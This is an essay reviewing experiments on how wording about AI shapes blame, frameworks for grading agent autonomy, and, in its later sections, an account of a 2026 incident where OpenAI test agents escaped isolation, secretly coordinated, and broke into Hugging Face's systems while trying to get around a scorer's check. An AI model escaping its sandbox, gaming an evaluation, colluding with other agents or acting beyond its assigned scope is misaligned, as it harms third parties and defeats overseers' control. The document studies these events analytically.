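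In their first study, people who anthropomorphized the AI more than the median participant also held it more responsible (an average of 4.75, compared with 3.03). But the researchers measured anthropomorphism with four questions based on the simulator experiment. If these were also mostly about planning and sensing, the study may instead show that people hold an AI more responsible when they think it is more capable.

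The second study described the AI to some participants as a tool that an artist used, and to others as an AI artist in its own right. Participants who read about the AI artist assigned more responsibility to the AI and the technologist, and less to the human artist. When Epstein and colleagues asked participants to divide about $400,000 in prize money or fines among the people involved, the "AI artist" wording also lowered the human artist's share and raised the technologist's.

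The AI artist had both agency and human qualities, so the experiment can't show which of them affected how the money was allocated. Epstein and colleagues acknowledge that a writer who describes an AI as making decisions will often describe it as having desires too, and they call for research that separates agency from human qualities.

The versions also differed in what the humans had done. One described a person manipulating the AI, and the other described the AI acting independently, so a reader of the second might reasonably conclude that the human artist had contributed less. The candle example is somewhat different, because both sentences describe the same event and the reader can work out that Mrs. Smith knocked the candle over.

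When the AI seemed to act, people took credit from the person using it and gave some of that credit to the technologist who had built it. The technologist's gain is the most useful result because it shows that people hadn't simply lost sight of the humans. Similarly, if a sheepdog wins a competition with hardly any commands, people may think less of the handler on the day and more of whoever trained the dog.

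This seems to conflict with the Dr. A.I. story, where the company that created it lost responsibility. The difference may come from the other people in each story. In the art story, credit could move from the user to the builder, while the Dr. A.I. story had no user apart from the patients. One case also concerned a company and the other an individual. Neither experiment was designed to test these differences, so for now the safest conclusion is that agentive wording doesn't affect all the humans in a story equally.

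### Eight pages about AI

The largest of these experiments on wording found almost no effect. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) analyzed 815 responses from Americans with no background in computer science. Of these, 718 came from people who read seven or eight pages about either large language models or recommendation systems. The researchers took the articles from real news features, explainers and company posts, and edited each into an anthropomorphic and a non-anthropomorphic version.

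The anthropomorphic version of one article said that nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other version said that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them". One version of an article about recommendation systems called them "smart engines" that make predictions, and the other called them "complex sets of algorithms" that companies use to make predictions.

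Participants answered questions before and after reading. For some questions, they ranked the user, the developer or deployer, and the AI by how responsible each was for a harm, such as a restaurant chatbot giving a customer the wrong information about allergies. Other questions were about losing control of AI, replacing human workers, testing AI for safety, and AI's effect on society.

Hou and colleagues analyzed the answers with Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. A Bayes factor of 7 in favor of no effect means the data are seven times as likely if the wording makes no difference as if it makes some difference. An ordinary significance test can't provide this kind of evidence for a lack of effect. The researchers counted values above 3 as moderate evidence and values above 10 as strong.

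| Outcome | Both topics together | Language models | Recommendation systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's responsibility | 6.67 | 2.64 | 1.55 |
| Developer's responsibility | 6.36 | 4.91 | 3.63 |
| AI's responsibility | 7.32 | 2.82 | 4.33 |
| Loss of human control | 7.14 | 1.94 | 4.88 |

All the values in the table favor no effect, though some are too low to be conclusive. With both topics combined, the evidence favored no effect on 12 of the 13 outcomes and was inconclusive on the other, whether AI would match human teachers. The anthropomorphic articles about language models also didn't lead people to describe a chatbot more anthropomorphically in their own words.

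This seriously challenges critics who assume that such language distorts public opinion, but it is a less direct challenge to the claim that talk of agency hides the people in control. The articles were general and reported no particular harm, and the questions about harm used the same wording for everyone. So the experiment tested whether anthropomorphic language in an article affects a later judgment about something else. Petersen and Almor tested a much more direct effect, whether the wording of a report affects judgments about the harm in that same report.

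Hou and colleagues also changed both attributions at once. They describe two forms of anthropomorphic language about AI and illustrate them with four sentences. "AI is crafting content" uses a human-associated verb and makes the AI the agent. "AI is producing content" only makes the AI the agent, "AI is being used to craft content" only uses the human-associated verb, and "AI is being used to produce content" does neither. These two features are very close to giving a machine human qualities and treating it as acting on its own. But the articles that participants read mostly combined the two features or removed both. If the two attributions change judgments in opposite directions, as they did with Iris, combining them could hide both effects.

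Removing the AI as agent did not always put people in its place. In one article, the anthropomorphic version had a model that "read through the example sums repeatedly", while the other version said the sums "were processed repeatedly", without saying by whom. Both versions had already named the two researchers who left the experiment running, so the edit added nothing about the people involved. The articles about recommendation systems did mention companies more often in the non-anthropomorphic version. They were a better test of whether naming the people matters, and the evidence there also favored no effect on the developer's responsibility.

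To check that a single reading session can change opinions at all, the researchers gave 97 people articles about catastrophic risks from AI. These readers became much more negative about AI's effect on society and less confident in safety testing, but they hardly changed their rankings of responsibility. The average rank of the user, developer or AI moved by no more than 0.11 in any group, on a scale from 1 to 3. Judgments of responsibility may be stable and rarely affected by wording, or the ranking may be too crude to detect a small change. A ranking also can't record that someone blames the developer and the AI more than before, because one party can move up only if another moves down.

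The check is more reassuring for the questions about loss of control than it first appears, because what people read does seem to have affected how much they worried about control, even though the anthropomorphic wording didn't. The questions after reading included more extreme statements than the questions before, such as that humans may become unable to turn off advanced AI, and agreement fell in every group. On a five-point scale, it fell by about 0.7 points among people who had read about recommendation systems, 0.3 to 0.4 among those who had read about language models, and 0.14 among those who had read about catastrophes.

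Hou and colleagues warn that small effects could build up over years of reading such language, which one session can't measure. They also cite two earlier studies that found no overall effect of anthropomorphic or trust-related wording on judgments of AI products, so the case for a large effect from a single reading is weak.

### A robot with or without an operator

Other experiments change how much a machine does by itself without changing its human qualities. This research goes back at least to *Who Should I Blame?* (Kim and Hinds, 2006), a conference paper on how a robot's autonomy and transparency affect people's attributions.

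Furlough, Stokes and Gillan later gave 164 people several stories about workplace accidents involving a person and a robot. In some stories the person operated the robot, and in others the robot was autonomous and the person only monitored it. Participants usually blamed the person in the first case and the robot in the second, according to *Darn You, R2! When Do We Blame Robots?*, a press release from NC State, the researchers' university.

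The researchers are more cautious in their abstract, which the release reprints. Participants divided the blame among the human, the robot and factors in the environment. They blamed a non-autonomous robot only slightly more than the environment, and an autonomous robot almost as much as the human. In general, they still blamed the human most.

These participants were reacting to information about who was in control. Someone who only monitors a robot has less control over it than someone who operates it, so it is reasonable to blame her less. The participants also had no option to blame the manufacturer or the employer, so the study can't show whether the autonomous robot took blame from them as well. Gillan wondered whether employers might want robots that can take the blame for errors, since this would make it harder to hold human employees accountable. Employers might also like a robot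 that takes the blame instead of them.

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) reports another experiment that compared an AI with a person. Each participant read about one level of agency (low, medium or high) and judged both the AI and the person. On average across the levels, participants rated the AI as more of a cause than the person (73 compared with 60) but hardly more to blame (65 compared with 62). People can evidently see a machine as the main cause of a harm without blaming it correspondingly more, which counts against the assumption that people blame whatever they see as the origin of a harmful act.

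How participants divided the blame depended strongly on the level of agency, while the total showed no clear change. So in this experiment, when one party's blame rose, the other's tended to fall. Critics of talk about machine agency fear this effect. It differs from the case of the bakery's driver, where both the driver and the bakery can take plenty of blame. But the pattern between two parties may not hold when people divide blame among everyone involved, including a company.

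Changing a machine's autonomy might also change what people think about its mind. Kneer and Stuart (2021), in *Playing the Blame Game with Robots*, investigated why people morally blame AI systems. They hypothesized that people think such systems can have the states of mind that make a person guilty, such as knowing about a risk. If they are right, a reader who blames an autonomous robot may be attributing some knowledge to it as well as agency. That would go beyond a belief about who was in control, but it wouldn't require believing that the robot feels anything.

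### Autonomous, sentient, both or neither

In *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, Pauketat, Shank and colleagues come closest to changing the two attributions independently. In four preregistered experiments with 2,702 people, they described an AI as autonomous (able to govern itself), sentient (able to sense and feel), both or neither.

Describing the AI as sentient did more than describing it as autonomous to make people attribute a mind to it and think that AI deserves moral consideration. Describing it as autonomous did more to make AI seem threatening. Gray and Wegner had earlier found that people were disturbed by a computer that could feel but not by one that could plan. The two results seem to conflict, but someone might be disturbed by a particular machine without thinking that it will do harm or that AI in general threatens people.

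Describing the AI as sentient also made people see it as more autonomous, and describing it as autonomous made people see it as more sentient, but the first effect was larger. Gray and Wegner's readers did not think a computer with feelings was any better at planning, but autonomy is different from planning ability, and the newer experiments had far more participants. So the critics may be partly right that talk of sentient AI encourages people to see it as acting on its own. The weaker effect in the other direction suggests that people can more easily think of an AI as autonomous without thinking it feels than think it feels without thinking it is autonomous.

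These experiments measured support for AI policies, not whom people blame for a harm. Describing the AI as autonomous made AI seem more threatening but did not change that support. Autonomy in the sense of governing oneself is also not quite the same as independent agency, because a company could keep a self-governing AI under close direction.

### What is still missing

The table compares the experiments by what they changed, what they kept the same and what they found.

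| Study | What changed | What stayed the same | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waytz and colleagues, first comparison | Whether the car could steer itself | No name or voice; same crash | More blame for the car and its makers |
| Waytz and colleagues, second comparison | Name, gender and voice | Self-driving; same crash | Less blame for the car and its makers |
| Petersen and Almor | AI as doer or instrument | The harm and the name "Dr. A.I." | Equal averages; effects that depended on experience |
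| Epstein and colleagues, second study | Tool or humanlike AI artist | The human roles and the picture | More responsibility for the AI and technologist, less for the artist |
| Hou and colleagues | Human verbs and AI as agent, mostly together | The articles' content; the later questions about harm | Little or no effect |
| Furlough and colleagues | Whether a person operated or monitored the robot | The type of accident | Much more blame for the autonomous robot |
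| Pauketat and colleagues | Autonomy and sentience, separately | Description of an AI | Autonomy raised threat more; sentience raised moral consideration more |

Studies that varied who controlled the machine found large effects, while those that varied only the wording found small or doubtful ones. This is mildly encouraging, because people should care more about who controlled a machine than about how someone described it. But real reports often leave out who was in control, so readers have only the wording to go on.

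Nobody in this group of studies has changed human qualities and agency separately, through wording alone, and then asked whom people blame. The loan refusal could serve as an example. Everyone would read that a bank had wrongly refused a loan after its program, Penny, gave the applicant a low score. The last sentence would come in four versions:

- The bank refused the loan, using its program.
- The program refused the loan.
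- The bank refused the loan, using Penny, who felt sorry for the applicant.
- Penny, who felt sorry for the applicant, refused the loan.

Participants would then rate the blame due to the program, the bank and the company that wrote the program separately, rather than rank them, so that blame could rise for all three at once. They would also say whether Penny could feel sorry and whether anyone at the bank could have stopped the refusal. Their answers would show whether the sentences had changed the attributions they were meant to change, which the four questions about Iris could not show.

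Half the participants could first read a short account of who had bought the program and who had chosen the cutoff score. If the wording affected only the other half, sociotechnical blindness would be a good explanation, and the remedy would be to tell people who is involved. The experimenters could also vary the facts, so that in some stories an employee reviews every refusal and in others nobody does. They could then compare the effect of a misleading sentence with the effect of a real difference in control.

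The study would need many hundreds of people, since the effects of wording seem to be small. If "The program refused the loan" reduced blame for the bank equally whether or not Penny felt sorry, attributing agency would be enough to hide the people in control. If it reduced blame only when Penny felt sorry, Petersen and Almor would be right that the effect depends on anthropomorphizing. If Penny's sorrow reduced blame even in the sentence where the bank refused the loan, critics would have a reason to worry about human qualities even when no agency is attributed to the program.

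## Machines that do act without step-by-step direction

Wanenchak's complaint about drones depended on the fact that, in 2013, people were flying them. She allowed for this to change, writing in her essay at The Society Pages only that most drones were "not (yet) autonomous". A person can now give some programs a goal and leave them overnight to choose and carry out a long series of steps that nobody spelled out. It is accurate to say that such a program chose those steps. But people may still have set the goal, supplied the tools and kept the means of stopping it, so attributing agency to the program can be accurate for only part of what happened.

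### What AI agents do in late 2026

Engineers now call such a program an AI agent. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines an agent as a software system that includes one or more AI models and takes actions in some environment, such as clicking a button on a website for its user. The paper's main example is an agent that can browse the web, write documents and run code. If someone asks it how generative AI has affected the American economy, it can search for studies, download data, analyze them and write up the results.

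AI companies also use agents to develop AI. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining this work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, mostly because of AI. Human researchers still controlled the process and used the models largely as research assistants, although METR saw "some signs that fully autonomous contributions will play a larger role soon".

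The best-known measure of what agents can do unaided is METR's time horizon. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describes it as the time humans take to complete software tasks that an AI solves with 50 percent probability. In May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* put the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, the limit of what METR could reliably measure with its tasks. The 16 hours refers to how long the tasks take a skilled person, not how long the model worked.

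METR had found that the time horizon doubled about every four months. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues presented METR's newer evaluations in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). These included longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one, models had to design new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. The models remained better at coding than at work requiring judgment.

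A longer horizon is also hard to interpret. Fithian reanalyzed the results of 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking a person 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for the AIs than tasks taking two minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects that tasks with automatic scoring are tidier than real work. He cites data from inside OpenAI and Google and argues that agents there manage far shorter tasks than the benchmark suggests.

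The time horizon measures what an agent can do without help, not whether anyone lets it do so. An agent that could work alone for a day might still have to ask permission every ten minutes.

### Grading agents by what the user does

Feng and colleagues grade agents on five levels by how much they leave to the user. In their example, the model, the tools and the request about the economy stay the same at every level, and only the user's part changes.

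| Level | User's role | How the agent handles the request |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Suggests searches and summarizes reports while the user plans and runs the project |
| 2 | Collaborator | Drafts a plan, shares the work with the user, and lets the user take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | Leads the work and asks the user for preferences and expert advice |
| 4 | Approver | Works alone unless it gets stuck, needs a password or reaches a step that requires approval |
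| 5 | Observer | Does everything, while the user can only read the logs or press an emergency off-switch |

Because the same model can work at any of these levels, Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as the developer's decision, not an automatic result of greater capability. They also distinguish it from agency, which they define as the capacity to form an intention (loosely, an impetus to act) and carry it out. A program that can use only a calculator has little agency, but it has a lot of autonomy if it does sums all day unsupervised. An agent with many tools that keeps asking for advice has more agency and less autonomy.

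A machine's level on the scale does not depend on its name, voice or feelings. Penny, the bank's apologetic chat assistant, could work at level 1, while a nameless program that produces only columns of figures could work at level 5.

The levels are a less reliable guide to human control. Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever makes the initial request, which can be another AI agent. So an agent might be at level 1, where it takes no step without an order, even though all its orders come from software. The levels also leave out the developer, who may be able to retrain or withdraw an agent that its user can only watch. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for agents that organizations build for themselves, adopts the five levels and calls for stricter controls at the higher ones. An organization using it would also need to check whether the "user" at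 each level was a person.

### Four dimensions of agency

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) grades AI agents separately on four properties, each from 0 to 5. Autonomy is the capacity to act without outside direction or control. Efficacy is the ability to perceive and affect an environment, and the same degree of influence gets a higher grade in the physical world than in a simulation. Goal complexity depends on how well an agent can break a goal into smaller ones and balance them against each other. Generality is the range of tasks an agent can do. The table shows the grades for four systems.

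| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

These systems are old by the standards of 2026, but the comparison is still useful. The two chatbots are much easier to mistake for a person than the other two systems, yet the car has the highest grades for autonomy and efficacy and matches Claude on goal complexity. Judging the systems' agency by their conversation would therefore put them in the wrong order. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also say that an agent needn't have mental states like a human's. They give the example of a robot, which may find its way around a room without having humanlike beliefs about it.

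Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's grades for efficacy depend on three kinds of environment: simulated ones, ones that an agent affects only through people, and physical ones. Software that changes files on another company's computers fits none of these well, since the files are real and the software changes them without a person acting in between. But Kasirzadeh and Gabriel stress that an agent's profile changes with its tools and surroundings. If an agent gets out of a simulation, its efficacy rises even though the model hasn't changed.

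### A mouse, some ice and some cheese

Using either scale means assuming that the thing being graded is an agent. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) propose a test: roughly, a system is an agent if it would adapt its behavior when its actions influenced the world differently. They contrast a firm, which would change its prices if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price, with a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe but wouldn't adapt if the pipe were wider.

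In their worked example, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares and can go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it meant to go with probability 0.75 and slips the other way with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. The mouse's chances of getting it are:

- Going right: 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70
- Going left: 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.30

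The mouse goes right. An experimenter then moves the cheese so that it is on the left nine times out of ten, and gives the mouse enough trials to learn this. Going left now gives the better chance of finding the cheese, so the mouse starts going left. The experimenter could instead leave the cheese where it was and change the ice so that the mouse slips three times out of four. Going left would then be the better way to reach the right-hand square, and a mouse that had learned about the ice would go left.

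In the original setup, a clockwork mouse that always goes right would do just as well as the real one, and an observer who watched only that setup couldn't tell them apart. After either change, the clockwork mouse would still go right, and its chance of getting the cheese would fall to 0.30.

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, offer a different test, based on observing a system's behavior. It compares how well that behavior is predicted by rules for responding to inputs and how well it is predicted by a goal. If the two kinds of description start at even odds and the behavior is nine times as likely under the descriptions with goals, the probability that the system is an agent is 0.9. The test quantifies the intentional stance, but Kenton and colleagues object that a method based only on what a system actually does may count the rock as an agent.

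A thermostat isn't an agent under Kenton and colleagues' own test, because an existing thermostat would keep switching the heater on in the cold even if someone had altered the heater so that it cooled the room. The thermostat together with the process that created it does count as an agent, because its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the altered heater. Kenton and colleagues say much the same about most systems trained by reinforcement learning, whose rules stop changing when training ends.

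Agents built on language models are harder to classify. The model's training is over, but if an agent reads mid-task that its actions will have different results, it can act differently. That looks like the kind of adaptation the test is meant to detect, at least within the task. Either way, to apply the test we have to say whether we mean the software alone or the software together with the people who made it. People often leave this unclear when they say that a machine acted.

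### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could break into software. Agents running on these models got out of OpenAI's isolated environments and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. On 26 August, OpenAI published its account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), and METR published a separate one, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

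METR's three investigators, including one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI and focused on the week of 7 to 13 July. OpenAI set the period they could examine and could remove nonpublic information from what they published. METR reports that, except where noted, the redactions left out nothing important to its conclusions. It had to use AI agents, which it calls "often-unreliable", to read much of the material.

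OpenAI had meant the agents to work separately, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files. They divided up the work, and about 700 took part in the attack. According to METR, the attack's main purpose seems to have been to find out how the automated scorer worked, so that the agents could get a passing score. METR also found that agents joined in even though they had written in their working notes that the attack was outside their assigned task. Such notes may not reveal what caused the behavior, but because they were written before it, they are better evidence than the reasons a chatbot gives afterward.

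OpenAI reports that most of the agents already had the piece of data that counted as a correct answer. They had also read that the scorer would check whether they had obtained it in the intended way, and they kept looking for a way around that check. OpenAI's version of the scorer had no such check, so the agents were acting on a false description of what their actions would lead to. Under Kenton and colleagues' test, we would expect an agent to act on what it had read in this way, but a proper test would require running the same agents again with a correct description of the scorer.

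It is less clear that each agent was choosing for itself. One agent sent out hundreds of assignments, and METR found that nine of 30 randomly sampled runs had received work that originated with it. OpenAI describes another agent that paused after noting that it shouldn't harm real systems. A different agent then posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. Some of these agents seem to have been carrying out parts of what a larger group was doing, though no person was directing the group.

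People had, however, set up the situation in which this happened. OpenAI had told the models to break into software and had run them with fewer safeguards than its public products have. The test had 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board during the incident. Some tasks were impossible, though METR says the people who wrote them hadn't intended that. During one training run that contributed to the main model, agents increasingly searched for hidden files and probed the limits of their tools, and the training reinforced this. OpenAI thinks this reinforcement may have made the later behavior more likely.

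OpenAI's staff had several chances to stop the agents. In late May an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who dealt with a security problem on 5 July didn't realize how far this had gone. Their team rebuilt the affected service, which happened to erase the messages, and the tests resumed. The company's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, eight days after the attack on Hugging Face began and three days after Hugging Face disclosed it publicly. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* claims in a section heading that guardrails already in use on the company's products would have detected the incident as unsafe. METR didn't check OpenAI's claims as part of its inquiry, but if this one is correct, the company had a way to catch the agents and wasn't using it.

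Feng and colleagues had suggested that careful development of level 5 agents might be justified in a closed environment, where the agents' actions can't affect the outside world. OpenAI's tests were similar, but the environment wasn't closed.

### Rogue AI and an accidental attack

OpenAI's first statement, on 21 July, was headlined "OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation" (OpenAI, 2026). This wording presents the company whose agents attacked and the company they attacked as partners, and omits who caused the incident. OpenAI is much more direct at the start of its August post, where it states that OpenAI models circumvented controls and compromised Hugging Face's systems. METR similarly writes of a hack that "OpenAI agents" coordinated, which attributes the action to the agents and identifies whose they were.

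In August, Fortune (2026) called the same events a "rogue AI incident". "Rogue" is accurate in that nobody had ordered the attack. But it also suggests a machine that has turned against its makers for its own purposes, and most of what the agents did was aimed at getting a passing score on a test that OpenAI had set. However, OpenAI found that some agents had stopped working on their own tasks and were collecting whatever might be useful to the group. A reader who knows only that the AI went rogue also wouldn't guess that it had fewer safeguards than usual or that a team had seen similar behavior in May.

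An earlier article made nearly the opposite mistake by making the agents sound innocent. In late July, Fortune (2026) wrote in a heading that the AI "didn't know it was hacking" and was just completing a task. That account doesn't fit the notes METR and OpenAI published a month later. In one, an agent described what it was doing as attacking a third party, "potentially outside intended scope".

The title of the programmer Simon Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026) presents OpenAI as the attacker and mentions AI only in the company's name. A reader learns at once who should answer for the attack. "Accidental" accurately describes the company's intentions, but it could also describe an engineer typing the wrong address, and the title leaves out the hundreds of agents working toward the same end.

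Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) opens by reporting that OpenAI overlooked or didn't act on repeated signs that its models were using security holes and escaping their test environments. The sentence describes both the company and the models as acting, and the part about the models makes the company look worse.

### Tool or agent

Some critics think people shouldn't call any of these systems agents. Margaryan (2025) argues this in *AI is not an agent*, an essay published by the Oxford Internet Institute. She calls it a mistake to think, as the historian Yuval Harari said in a television interview, that AI "is not a tool, it is an agent" and can make decisions by itself. She defines agency as acting with forethought and intention while monitoring and reflecting on oneself, and says machines can't currently do this. She thinks AI should remain a tool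 that people use for their own purposes. She also rejects talk of "collaboration" with AI because it treats humans and machines as equals and anthropomorphizes the machines.

Her best argument is about power. When people describe agency as passing from humans to machines, she writes, it would be more accurate to say it passes to those who design and control the machines. The July incident gives her considerable support. The agents found their own way to Hugging Face, but OpenAI chose the test, the safeguards and the training, and Hugging Face had no say in any of them. Timaite and Castelle worried similarly about companies that blame their "agents".

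"Tool" is a less convincing description of what happened. When someone breaks a window with a hammer, we can ask who was using the hammer and why. Nobody was using the agents to attack Hugging Face, so an investigator looking for someone using them that way wouldn't find anyone. The agents also didn't behave like a malfunctioning tool, such as a drill that stops or overheats. They kept working for days and tried one route after another. This planning is also relevant to Margaryan's definition, which includes forethought. Margaryan could reply, perhaps rightly, that the agents had no real intentions, but the risk to Hugging Face's servers was the same either way.

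Denying that the agents acted would also make it harder to prepare for the next incident. A company that thinks of its software as a tool might only check that its instructions are right. A company that expects an agent to look for other routes when the intended one fails has to isolate the agent properly, monitor it, and make sure it can safely give up on an impossible task. OpenAI says it is building more isolated test environments, restricting internet access and spending more on monitoring. In its August post, it called the incident a "warning shot" and evidence that AI agents can take "dangerous actions that no human directed".

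The Decoder reports that METR wants independent researchers to investigate such cases in much more depth. They would try to trace an agent's misbehavior to particular training runs and ask whether it would have done something worse in other circumstances. These questions would make no sense for a simple tool like a hammer. The answers would also concern people, because people decide what the training rewards. Wanenchak thought that attributing agency to a machine without humanity too often "obscures rather than reveals". Here it can reveal something about the people in control, provided that the investigation examines their decisions as well as the machine.

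Margaryan's position is therefore stronger as a view about how people should build and use AI than as a description of what these agents did. Someone can agree with her that humans should be in charge and still say that the agents acted without human direction for a few days in July.

### Human likeness and responsibility

In 1995, the computer scientists Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings separated this kind of agency from human likeness, a distinction described in *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025). Under their weak notion, an agent is autonomous, interacts with other agents, responds to its environment and takes the initiative in pursuing goals. Their stronger notion adds humanlike properties, such as belief, intention and obligation. The agents that attacked Hugging Face fairly clearly fit the weak notion, and nobody had to decide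 whether they also fit the stronger one to establish that they acted.

The agents produced some strikingly human text. METR quotes one that wrote "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board" when it found the others. Agents also gave themselves names, made requests and offered each other help. METR writes that they "expressed great excitement", which is accurate as a description of their words. But language models are trained on human writing, so these words are a poor reason to conclude that anything felt excited. The attack could have gone ahead in the same way if the agents had exchanged the same information in bare codes. Their division of labor isn't distinctively human either, since ants also divide labor.

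It also doesn't follow that the agents, or nobody, should answer for the attack. In law, an agent traditionally acts for someone else. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) quotes the American definition of an agent as a person who agrees to act on behalf of another, the principal, and subject to the principal's control. Software doesn't agree to anything, so the definition doesn't fit it exactly, and *Governing AI Agents* (2025) notes that computer scientists define agency differently from lawyers and economists. A company doesn't show that its product is responsible for anything by calling it an agent.

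OpenAI seems not to have foreseen the attack on Hugging Face, but this is hardly a case of Matthias's responsibility gap. Some of OpenAI's staff had seen agents communicating and reaching the internet about six weeks earlier, so the company had warning that agents could escape its control.

The same reasoning applies to less dramatic uses. The bank might replace its scoring program with an agent that gathers an applicant's records, decides how to weigh them and refuses loans without anyone reviewing the result. The letter saying that the system turned her down by itself would then be largely true. But the bank would still have decided to let an agent refuse loans unchecked, and the applicant could still complain to it.
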